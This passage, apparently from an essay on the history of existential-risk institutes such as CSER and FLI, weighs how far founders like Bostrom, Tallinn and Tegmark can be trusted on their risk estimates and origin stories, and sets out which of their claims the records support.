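The founders reply that none of this shows whether the danger is real. Price (2023) quoted a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about AI and extinction sounded "closer to a religion than research", and he called the article dismissive. Tallinn's rule is to judge an argument without regard to who makes it. By that rule, it wouldn't matter if Bostrom feared extinction because he wanted to live forever, or if Tallinn enjoyed the company of the people involved.

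They are right about arguments that readers can check for themselves. A calculation about vacuum decay is no worse because its authors knew each other. Their reply is weaker for numbers such as Bostrom's 25% or Tallinn's one in four, which rest on judgement. Readers can't check that judgement, so the person's friends, hopes and funders are fair evidence about how far to trust it. The same applies to critics such as Torres, who left the field after a bitter dispute with it and also has a change of mind to explain.

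The founders have also made admissions that a purely promotional account would not need, and which people seldom invent. Price said that he was no expert on AI, and Aguirre said that his own forecasting site had been of little use to FLI.

### What the records support

The best-supported claims are about who was worried before the institutes existed. Bostrom, Rees and Hawking had all published or spoken about catastrophe before anyone could have recruited them to CSER or FLI. The order of events in Price's and Tegmark's stories is also right, once Tegmark's resolution is dated to 2014. Tallinn's accounts of meeting Yudkowsky in March 2009 are consistent, but the evidence all comes from him.

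The founders' claims about what first drew them to their subjects remain unproven. Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that as a teenager in a hammock he decided that the two biggest questions he could think of were the universe and the mind. Bostrom says he has wondered about humanity's future since his teens. Both may be right, but people who have spent decades on a subject can easily read its beginnings back into their adolescence, and neither man has published anything from those years that would settle the question.

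Some of the other questions may be easier to answer. Tallinn's first email to Yudkowsky will be dated, and so will the files of the program he wrote to read the essays in order. If either man still has them, the dates could show how long Tallinn had been reading before he sat down in the café.
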